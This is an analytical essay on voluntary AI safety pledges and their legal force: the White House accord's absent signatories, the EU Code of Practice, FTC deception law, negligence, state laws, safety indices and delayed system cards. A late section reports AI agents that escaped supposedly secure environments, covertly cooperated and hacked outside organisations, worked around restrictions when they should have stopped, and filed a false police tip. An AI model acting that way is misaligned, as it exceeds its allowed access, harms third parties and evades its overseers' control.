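Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies didn't sign the accord. If people generally read a missing signature as a sign of guilt, we would expect them to do so here, because both companies are among the largest in the industry, the list of signatories was short and public, and Zuckerberg had called the text "an accord that the whole industry could come to". Microsoft stood out most because, of the five developers known to have testing agreements with CAISI, it was the only one that didn't sign.

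Neither company appears to have given a public reason, and no prominent critic, official or rival seems to have held the missing signatures against them. People did notice, and Stan mentioned both companies in a headline two days after the lunch, but didn't suggest they had anything to hide.

This counts against the simplest version of the thesis, that a company falls under suspicion merely because its peers have joined and it hasn't. It is weaker evidence against a more careful version, because several things protected Microsoft and Amazon that hadn't protected Meta in June.

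Nobody is known to have pressed Microsoft and Amazon to sign the accord after the lunch. In Meta's case, the New York Times could report that the company hadn't yet agreed to something the government wanted from it. It isn't certain that Microsoft and Amazon refused to sign. Zuckerberg's draft and Huang's canvassing make it likely that the two companies' leaders knew about the text beforehand, but they may not have been asked to sign it. Neither company could be called the last holdout, because there were two of them and other guests hadn't signed either. Lisa Su, the chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, was at the lunch, but AMD isn't on the list, while its competitor Nvidia is.

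Both companies also had a record of working with the administration. In March they had signed its voluntary pledge to pay for new electricity generation for their data centres, according to SiliconANGLE's *Big tech companies sign Trump’s voluntary pledge to protect Americans* (2026). They had also agreed to let the Pentagon use their AI on classified networks, as Engadget's *Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and NVIDIA will provide AI tech to Pentagon* reported. These deals don't make models safer, but they make it harder to portray the companies as uncooperative. Microsoft could also point to its CAISI agreement, which involves closer government scrutiny than anything in the accord.

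Finally, the accord commits companies to little that leading developers weren't already doing, so few people would expect only a careless company to refuse it. In terms of the earlier ten-lab example, careful and careless companies had about the same reason to sign, so outsiders could learn almost nothing from a missing signature. On this reading, the public was right to be unconcerned. Alternatively, the public might have paid too little attention to judge, as filmgoers apparently did when studios withheld films from critics. Under the two explanations, we would expect different reactions to a demanding pledge with a few absentees, but the reaction to the accord fits both.

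The comparison with June suggests that pressure depended more on who was asking than on how many companies had joined. After reporters revealed that a government with power over its products wanted an agreement, Meta said publicly that it hoped to sign one soon. Microsoft and Amazon faced no comparable request and still hadn't signed two months later. This reading is only plausible, because there is just one case on each side and the cases differ in many other ways.

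### The December deadlines

In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to oversee AI policy, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. On 3 December, members of this task force met the six signatories and agreed the first dates for the accord. (The White House listed SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, in place of xAI.) Stan sets out the dates from the White House statement:

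| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a dated plan for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

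The wording is weakest for the last item. The companies only "will aim" to have the committee meet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, another Reuters report. They also agreed to monitor their models in "critical areas", but *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that nobody has yet defined these areas. The companies still face no penalty for missing a deadline.

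Dates make a broken promise easier to spot only if outsiders can check whether the company kept it. Outsiders can see a plan that a company has to announce, and reporters can ask each company to name its auditor. But the public may not learn about the internal team, the minimum standards or the committee's meeting unless the company chooses to describe them. The auditors' findings go to the board, and the accord doesn't require anyone to publish them.

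For now, the companies that signed the accord are more exposed to criticism than Microsoft and Amazon, which stayed out. A signatory that hasn't hired an auditor by January will have visibly broken its word, while Microsoft and Amazon have no deadlines to meet.

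## How voluntary codes and pledges acquire legal force

The White House accord has no penalties of its own, but a voluntary practice can still have legal consequences. Legislators can make following it the easiest way to comply with a law, as the EU has done, or require it, as California and New York have. A regulator can charge a company with deception for breaking a promise it published. After an accident, a court can compare a company's precautions with those its rivals usually take. Most of these consequences put companies that refuse at a disadvantage, but deception law often makes it safer not to promise anything.

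### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many kinds of tasks. Since August 2025, providers have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). If a model is advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

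The Act leaves providers a good deal of choice about how to do this. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, fills in the details in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs the Code can show that it complies with the Act by following it, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties but must show in another way that it meets them.

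In its questions and answers on the Code, the European Commission says that for signatories it will focus on checking whether they follow the Code. Its AI Office, which enforces these rules, also promised to treat early signatories that hadn't yet put every measure in place as acting in good faith. The Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) offered signatories greater predictability and announced that their names would be published on 1 August 2025, which would let anyone see which providers hadn't signed.

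A company that doesn't sign the Code must report its safety measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis" that compares those measures with the Code's. A company that rejects the Code may therefore still have to go through it line by line and justify each difference. The Commission also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models throughout each model's life.

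The Commission says it will scrutinize non-signatories more closely because it will know less about how they comply. That reason would apply equally to careful and careless companies, so it isn't an adverse inference. The scrutiny also gives a company a chance to show that it is careful, which a suspicious customer or journalist may not.

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it wouldn't sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote on LinkedIn that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He complained about legal uncertainty and measures beyond the Act's scope, and argued that the Code would hold back European companies that wanted to build on advanced models. He pointed out that more than 40 large European businesses had asked the Commission to delay the rules. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that companies that didn't sign would have to show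 compliance by other means and might face more scrutiny.

Kaplan's short post didn't say which measures he thought went too far, which made his objection hard to assess. Google signed the Code despite warning that it and the Act could slow the development of AI in Europe. So dislike of the text can't fully explain why Meta refused to sign, although Meta may have disliked it more or expected to lose less by staying out.

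Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. It objected to other parts of the Code as harmful to innovation and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Outsiders can learn more from this partial refusal than from Meta's complete one, because xAI accepted the chapter that a company with dangerous models would have most reason to avoid. Meta might also have objected mainly to the copyright rules, but outsiders can't infer that from its refusal of all three chapters.

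Some 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 full signatories:

- **Large American companies:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and ServiceNow.
- **Other providers:** AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, Pleias and WRITER.

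The European Commission's list showed xAI separately. Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu were still absent. Signatories can withdraw from the Code at any time, and the list had become shorter, but it still included every large developer that Euronews named in 2025. Accexible was on the list in April 2026 and had gone by September. Its departure attracted little attention, but one by Google or OpenAI would almost certainly attract more.

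### What the EU has done since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce risks, and fine it up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It can also ask a provider to withdraw a model from the EU market, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

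On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies, which the Commission didn't name. Only 22 companies had signed any part of the Code by September, so at least nine recipients were probably non-signatories. This doesn't establish that the Commission treated non-signatories more harshly, since nobody outside the Commission knows how many signatories also received a request.

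Some evidence suggests that cooperation spared companies a formal letter. Nemko Digital reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission hadn't sent the safety questions to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some of them. Most providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code, and the AI Office has spent the past year discussing compliance with providers in what it calls technical dialogues. A signatory may therefore have answered the same questions informally. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received requests, but none had replied before it published its story.

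The requests also suggest that the Code has come close to being compulsory. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, concludes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office now expects companies to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". The Act doesn't go that far, because it allows any adequate means of compliance. If Mätzler is right, a company that refuses to sign the Code still can't easily ignore its contents.

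As of early December 2026, no company appears to have been fined or formally investigated for refusing to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies known to have faced the closest questioning, are both signatories, so signing evidently didn't protect them once something had gone wrong. The EU was investigating them over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In November the Commission asked them for more information, including how many incidents there had been and what they had changed afterwards (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

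The Commission may also struggle to carry out its threat of extra scrutiny. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about one person for each company that received a request.

Even thorough checks would depend partly on the companies' own standards. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that providers still decide what counts as safe, which test result is conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public classification of these choices, so that outsiders could compare them without every company having to make the same ones. Uuk summarises a related open letter from three civil society groups, who want the EU to be able to verify what providers declare, such as their computing power and test results. Without verification,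 a careless signatory could satisfy the Code through its declarations alone.

### Charging a company with deception

In the United States, a company can get into legal trouble over a safety promise that no law required it to make. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which opened an inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, can use this rule without an AI-specific law.

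Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, the FTC must show that a company made a claim, left something out or did something that is likely to mislead customers who are acting reasonably. The claim, omission or act must also be material, meaning likely to affect what customers buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

Privacy policies show how voluntary statements can acquire legal force. In 1998 the FTC accused GeoCities, which hosted personal websites, of misleading its members about how it used their information. No general federal law required a website to have a privacy policy, but GeoCities had made claims about privacy that the FTC could compare with what the company did. The FTC couldn't have brought the same charge against a website that had made no such claims.

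The FTC has also applied the rule to AI products. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its software was free of racial and gender bias. That claim was about a product already on sale, but a frontier safety framework is mostly about what a company will do later, so a regulator has to wait for the company to break a commitment before acting.

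Suppose three labs each release a model that scores 30 per cent on a test of whether it can help make biological weapons, and none has had an outsider check its safeguards. The first lab had promised not to release any model scoring above 20 per cent without such a check. The second had written that it "takes biological risks seriously and consults experts where appropriate". The third had published nothing. All three have done the same thing, but only the first has clearly broken a promise. Its lawyers might reasonably advise it to make its next commitment as vague as the second lab's, or to publish none.

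Vague wording makes a breach hard to prove, which makes it easier for a careless lab to sign dishonestly. In the earlier calculation, when refusing also carried a penalty, the punishment for a breach had to exceed 100 to deter such a lab from signing, assuming a 20 per cent chance of catching it. If vague wording reduces the chance of proving a breach to 2 per cent, the punishment has to exceed 1,000.

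A careful lab also has reason to be vague, because it can't be sure it will keep a precise promise. A test might turn out to be flawed, or an evaluator might go out of business. When careful and careless labs both choose vague wording, outsiders learn little from a pledge, even though the law against deception is meant to make companies' statements more trustworthy.

A company can break the law by staying silent. International Harvester had long failed to warn farmers properly that hot fuel could spurt from its tractors. In 1984 the FTC decided that this silence was unfair, though not deceptive, because it caused serious injuries that farmers couldn't reasonably have avoided. An AI lab that hid a known danger from its users could face the same charge, but the charge would be harder to bring against a lab that merely declined to sign a pledge.

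Half-truths carry more legal risk than silence. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), a case about statements to investors, the Supreme Court held that a company doesn't violate the rule against misleading statements by saying nothing, but can violate it if leaving out facts makes its other statements misleading. By the same logic, a lab that publishes ten good test results and omits a terrible eleventh takes a bigger legal risk than one that publishes none.

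Deception law has two further limits for AI pledges. Few people choose a chatbot because of its maker's policy on biological weapons, so a company could argue that a broken promise about them wasn't material to customers, though business customers and investors may care more. And a company that openly revises its policy before departing from it may disappoint people without deceiving them.

The law does help outsiders when it comes to facts rather than promises. Grossman's sellers disclose because laws against deception stop them from lying. A lab takes little legal risk by accurately reporting a test it has already run. The pressure to stay silent is strongest for specific promises about the future, which make up most of what safety pledges contain.

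### Negligence and common practice

People harmed by an AI model can sue its developer for negligence even if the developer never promised anything. They generally have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it didn't take reasonable care, and that this caused the harm. To decide what care was reasonable, courts often look at what others in the same business do. If nearly every large developer tests its models for a certain danger before release, a jury may conclude that the test is practical and affordable, and that a developer that skipped it was careless.

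In this way a voluntary practice can become a legal expectation without any legislator or regulator acting. Courts are also more careful than the public about inferring fault when a developer opts out. A claimant has to show that the missing precaution led to a particular injury, and can't do so if, for example, a skipped test wouldn't have revealed the danger. The developer can also explain why it left the precaution out.

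Following common practice isn't a complete defence either. In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a storm sank two of the barges. Radio forecasts had warned of bad weather in time for the tugs to take shelter, but neither had a working receiver. Few tug companies supplied radios, so the tugs' owners could argue that they had been as careful as their competitors.

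Judge Learned Hand rejected that defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). He accepted that prudent practice is usually common practice, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new and available devices. Reliable receivers were cheap, and a tug towing several barges had a particular need for one. The owners were therefore liable, even though most of the industry had done the same.

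Signing a weak pledge therefore gives an AI company limited protection, even if every other developer has signed it, because a court can still consider whether the whole industry should have done more. A company that refused a common but useless practice can also use this argument, since it may have taken better precautions of its own.

Hand later suggested a way to decide what reasonable care requires. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), he wrote that a party is negligent if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L:

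B < P × L.

Suppose an outside evaluation costs $3 million and would reduce the chance of an accident causing $1 billion of damage from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. It would prevent an expected loss of $10 million, so by this standard the developer should pay for it, whether or not its rivals do. If the evaluation reduced the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would prevent an expected loss of $1 million and wouldn't be worth the cost. But nobody can estimate such probabilities well for a new AI model, so courts may rely more on what other companies do, which they can observe.

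So far no prominent AI case seems to have been decided on whether a developer followed the industry's safety practices. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her teenage son's suicide to proceed, including a negligence claim. The judge considered whether the app could count as a product and whether its output was protected as free speech, and the defendants agreed to settle in January 2026. In August 2025 the parents of another teenager, Adam Raine, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that it had cut short its safety testing to release a model before a rival did. Such an allegation could eventually lead a court to ask how much testing is normal.

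A company's own safety policy can also become evidence against it. American courts often let a jury hear that a defendant broke its internal rules, which gives companies another reason to avoid strict ones. New York's highest court limited this in *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), holding that breaking an internal rule isn't evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. If more courts took that approach, an AI company could set itself a demanding standard without risking more liability if it falls short.

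### California and New York make some practices compulsory

Legislators can make voluntary safety practices mandatory. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both apply to developers of "frontier models", meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. "Large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates, have the heaviest duties. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains the New York rules, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists the fines.

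| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Large developers | Large developers |
| Publish a report on each new frontier model | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Register with the state | Not required | Large developers |
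| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The first two rows cover the frontier safety framework and the system card, both of which began as voluntary disclosures. Large developers can no longer opt out of either by staying silent. Smaller frontier developers can still choose not to write a framework, and cost can explain that choice.

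Outside testing remains voluntary under SB 53, but a large developer must report how far it involved outside evaluators, even if it involved none. If it reports none, readers know that it skipped outside evaluation. It then loses some of the benefit of the doubt it had when it could say nothing and readers couldn't rule out an undisclosed evaluation.

The American fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.002 per cent of that revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3 per cent would be $1.5 billion. A company that disliked the rules could afford to pay the American fines for years. A court's finding that it had broken a safety law would do more damage, because customers and regulators would take that more seriously than a decision not to sign a voluntary code.

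New York is still setting up enforcement of its RAISE Act. The state's new AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened registration on 10 November, and a week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Illinois has a similar law, Senate Bill 315, which starts in 2027.

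Compulsory reporting doesn't necessarily inform the public. New York's incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so officials will know which developers have had serious incidents, but customers may not. An outsider who hears nothing about a company can't tell whether it had no incidents or reported several in confidence.

SB 53 also changes the legal risk of writing a precise framework. It requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they do. A company can no longer avoid this risk by publishing nothing, but it can still reduce it by wording its framework carefully.

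A dispute over OpenAI shows how much a framework's wording matters. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long periods, and that this wording had been ambiguous. It said it was confident it had complied with the law.

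A company that wants to avoid such disputes can write a clearer promise or a weaker one, and SB 53 permits both. It can still back away from a commitment later, but it must publish any material change to its framework, along with its reasons, within 30 days.

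## How outside graders and the press treat silence and candour

Researchers can publish a grade for an AI company that ignores their questionnaire, even though no law requires it to answer, and reporters can write about a document it hasn't published. Both put pressure on companies that stay silent. In 2026, however, companies that reported their own models' misconduct also faced criticism and questions from officials.

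### Who answers the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, publishes the best-known grades twice a year in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Institute staff collect the evidence, mostly from public documents. Seven outside experts grade each company in the areas they know best, and the institute averages the results. The index aims at "creating reputational pressure", according to the institute's two-page summary.

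In April 2026 the institute also sent each company 35 questions about topics that public documents rarely cover, such as whistleblowing and outside testing, and five companies answered.

| Company | Answered | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.01 | C | C+ |
| Meta | Yes | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
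| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | No | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | No | 0.33 | F | F |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. This may be because careless companies are less willing to answer, or because reviewers give low grades when they have little evidence. Refusing also lowers a company's score directly, because answering the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. This effect is probably small. If reviewers weighted all ten equally, moving from the lowest to the highest mark on that indicator would add about 0.07 to the overall score. Z.ai answered and finished only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba, which didn't.

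In December 2025, five of the eight companies then graded had responded to the questionnaire (Fortune, 2025), which the institute called "a win for transparency" in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). The five included xAI but not Meta. In the July 2026 edition, Meta responded and xAI didn't. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The questionnaire alone can't explain either move, because Meta had also published a much fuller safety framework, and reviewers criticised xAI over reports that its Grok chatbot had produced sexual images of children on a large scale.

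News coverage creates some of the pressure. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) named the four companies that hadn't responded. Companies don't always seem troubled by such stories. The American Bazaar reported that when NBC News asked about the December grades, Google DeepMind promised to keep improving its safety and governance, while xAI sent what looked like an automatic reply, "Legacy media lies".

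### How a missing answer becomes a low grade

One indicator in the Index is whether outside experts tested a company's leading model before release. Z.ai replied that it had commissioned no such tests. For DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, the reviewers were told only that there was no public mention of any. All four companies got an F for risk assessment.

If DeepSeek had hired outside experts and kept their report private, while Mistral had hired nobody, the reviewers would have seen the same entry for both. Private testing therefore scores the same on this indicator as no testing, and Z.ai got no visible credit for admitting that it hadn't done any outside testing. The F doesn't depend on this indicator alone, since reviewers grade the whole area and decide how much each indicator matters. These companies had also published little or nothing about their own tests for dangerous capabilities.

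The Future of Life Institute's grading scale defines an F in risk assessment as "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled." That describes what a company does, but the reviewers mostly know only what it publishes, and the institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to tell apart from poor practice. Its F is therefore an adverse inference, and whether it is fair depends on how likely a silent company is to have done the work. Silence on one indicator is weak evidence, but silence on nearly all of them is stronger because a company that had tested carefully would probably have found something it was willing to publish.

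Reviewers also disagreed about how to interpret silence. On governance, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three still got an F. The evidence sheets sometimes record an excuse, for example that the Chinese companies didn't submit a report under a G7 scheme because they aren't based in a G7 country. Reviewers also received a guide to Chinese regulation so that they wouldn't judge Chinese companies by an American habit of making voluntary promises.

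Answering a question can attract criticism that silence avoids. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished their work after many of its own staff had started using the model. The report criticised this and recommended that OpenAI assess such risks before broad internal use. Anthropic and Google DeepMind didn't say when their outside tests took place, and neither received that recommendation. OpenAI's frankness doesn't seem to have hurt it much, because it still ranked first for risk assessment.

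Signing pledges didn't guarantee a good grade. Mistral had signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU Code of Practice and came last, while Alibaba had signed neither and came sixth. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades also cover governance and transparency, so they don't measure how safely a particular model behaves.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

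A second scorecard avoids part of this problem by grading disclosure itself. Researchers at Stanford and other universities list 100 things a developer could reveal, from the sources of its training data to how people use its model. A company gets no credit for anything it doesn't reveal. A low score therefore shows that a company is secretive, but not whether it is careless.

The newest edition, from December 2025, scores 13 companies. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average fell from 58 to 41 in a year, although the researchers had made several indicators harder to meet. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26. xAI and the image generator Midjourney scored 14 each. Neither disclosed anything about its models' risks or how it reduced them, according to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute.

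Companies have become less willing to submit reports about themselves. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) states that 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to do so, down from 74 per cent in 2024. Of the 23 companies contacted in 2025, seven submitted a report. The researchers used public information to write reports on six others and score them: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. The remaining ten got no score, so a less prominent company can still avoid a bad mark by not replying.

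A company can decline to write a report and still be open. Anthropic didn't write one, but it had publicly disclosed nearly everything OpenAI had, and more. Still, companies that wrote their own reports and discussed them with the researchers generally scored much higher, though some of that difference reflects the effort they put into the index.

The scores also suggest that fear of coming last motivates companies only up to a point. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues think these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a very high one. Under full unravelling, the best of them would keep disclosing to stand apart from the rest. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses, such as IBM, scored much higher, perhaps because their customers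 ask more questions before buying.

A high transparency score doesn't show that a company handles severe risks well. IBM ranked first for transparency without having published a framework for such risks.

### Missing system cards: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4

Reporters notice silence most easily when a company fails to publish something it has published before. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. When the news site TechCrunch asked why, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said the release was experimental. She said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish a card when the model became generally available.

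Google published a short card on 16 April, after critical coverage, and a fuller one on 28 April. General release didn't come until June, so Google published earlier than Doshi had promised. This suggests the criticism had some effect, though Google may have changed its plans for other reasons. Even so, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter in August accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that outside testers had examined the model.

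xAI's delay was longer. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no safety documentation. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called its handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless". Both worked for competitors, which gave them an interest in embarrassing xAI, although Marks conceded that the other large labs' release practices had problems too. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI and directs the Center for AI Safety, responded that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. Outsiders who had assumed that it had run no tests were therefore wrong, if he was right, but they couldn't see the results.

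xAI published a card on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. It reported that Grok 4 had outscored human experts on some biology tests relevant to weapons. Users had therefore spent six weeks with a model whose maker knew something important about its risks and hadn't told them.

xAI published a card for its next major model, Grok 4.1, at the model's launch in November 2025. The criticism may have led xAI to publish on time, but the card was thin. It didn't assign the model a risk level or include tests of whether the model could speed up AI research. One of the institute's reviewers saw "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment. Reporters can easily check whether a card exists, but judging its quality takes an expert, so press pressure is better at getting companies to publish documents than at making those documents thorough.

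### Why did Meta disclose so much about Muse Spark?

Meta went much further with Muse Spark, the closed model it released in April 2026. Its safety report has more than 50 pages on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI. Meta reported that without safeguards the model reached the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Meta couldn't rule out that the model would substantially help someone make or release them. With safeguards, Meta rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower.

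The company also named eight outside organisations that had helped, including Apollo Research, which looked for signs of deception, and the cybersecurity firm Irregular. They finished testing before Meta let its staff use the model widely. But the report included no dedicated test of whether Muse Spark could manipulate people's beliefs, and Meta didn't specify whether these organisations were financially independent or free to publish.

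This was a sharp change for a company whose score in the Transparency Index had halved only months earlier. Several things could explain it:

- **The law:** California's SB 53 requires a report on each new frontier model. That explains why Meta published a report, but not why it was so long.
- **The closed release:** Outsiders couldn't download Muse Spark as they could the Llama models, so they depended more on what Meta told them.
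- **New leadership:** The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noticed a change in Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI after a reshuffle of its leaders.
- **A reassuring result:** Meta could pair its alarming finding with safeguards that, by its own account, dealt with the problem. It might have been less open if they had failed.

Bad grades may have contributed too, but xAI also had bad grades, was subject to the same law, and became less cooperative. Neither grades nor the law can therefore be the whole explanation, and the differences in leadership and results deserve more weight. Meta also chose differently for different practices. It published this report after refusing to sign the EU Code and while it still had no testing agreement with CAISI. Anyone who had concluded from those two refusals that Meta was generally secretive would have predicted a much shorter report.

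### When companies report their own models' misconduct

System cards usually describe what a model might do, but in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began describing harm their models had actually done. Agents from both companies had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other organisations. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and were later found to have been communicating and working together beforehand. Members of Congress demanded urgent action.

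On 9 October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June.

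Officials objected both to what the models had done and to how long the companies had taken to report it. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government learned of this only in September. The prime minister accepted that the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". In Philadelphia, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders. The police complained that the company had taken two months to detect and report it. Companies therefore have a reason to report sooner, to avoid anger about delays, but also a reason to keep quiet, to avoid anger about the incidents themselves.

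### Did the disclosures cause the FTC inquiry?

In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

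The timing makes it plausible that the disclosures prompted the inquiry. The FTC opened it in the summer, when the first incidents became public, and asked about incidents that outsiders knew of mostly because the companies had described them. Both companies known to have received subpoenas had been unusually open.

But the FTC had other reasons to investigate, at least in OpenAI's case. In September 2025 it ordered OpenAI, Meta, xAI and four other companies to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots as companions. Florida sued OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT in June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. These concerns could have led to questions about safeguards and privacy even if OpenAI had never reported a rogue agent. They don't explain the FTC's interest in Anthropic as well, since it wasn't one of the seven companies in the 2025 inquiry.

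Any comparison also needs to separate the incidents from the disclosures. Hugging Face was attacked and could have gone public itself, so OpenAI may never have been able to keep the attack secret. If regulators had learned of it from someone else, they might have asked harder questions, including why OpenAI had hidden it. Meta is a partial comparison because it revealed a similar breach in August, but the FTC hasn't named the other companies whose staff it contacted.

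The disclosures probably gave the FTC material for its inquiry, but there is no good evidence that they started it. Even without such evidence, a rival's lawyers may advise their client to reveal less, because two companies described their failures in detail and then received subpoenas.

### Warnings that serve the company

Some people distrust a company's candour because they think it benefits the company. In October 2025, after Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote about his fears of advanced AI, David Sacks accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". On this view, frightening the public leads to rules that large companies can afford to follow but start-ups can't. A month later, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude for espionage, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused it of scaring people so that governments would regulate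 open models out of existence. A frightening report can also advertise the model, since a model that can break into a well-defended company must be very capable.

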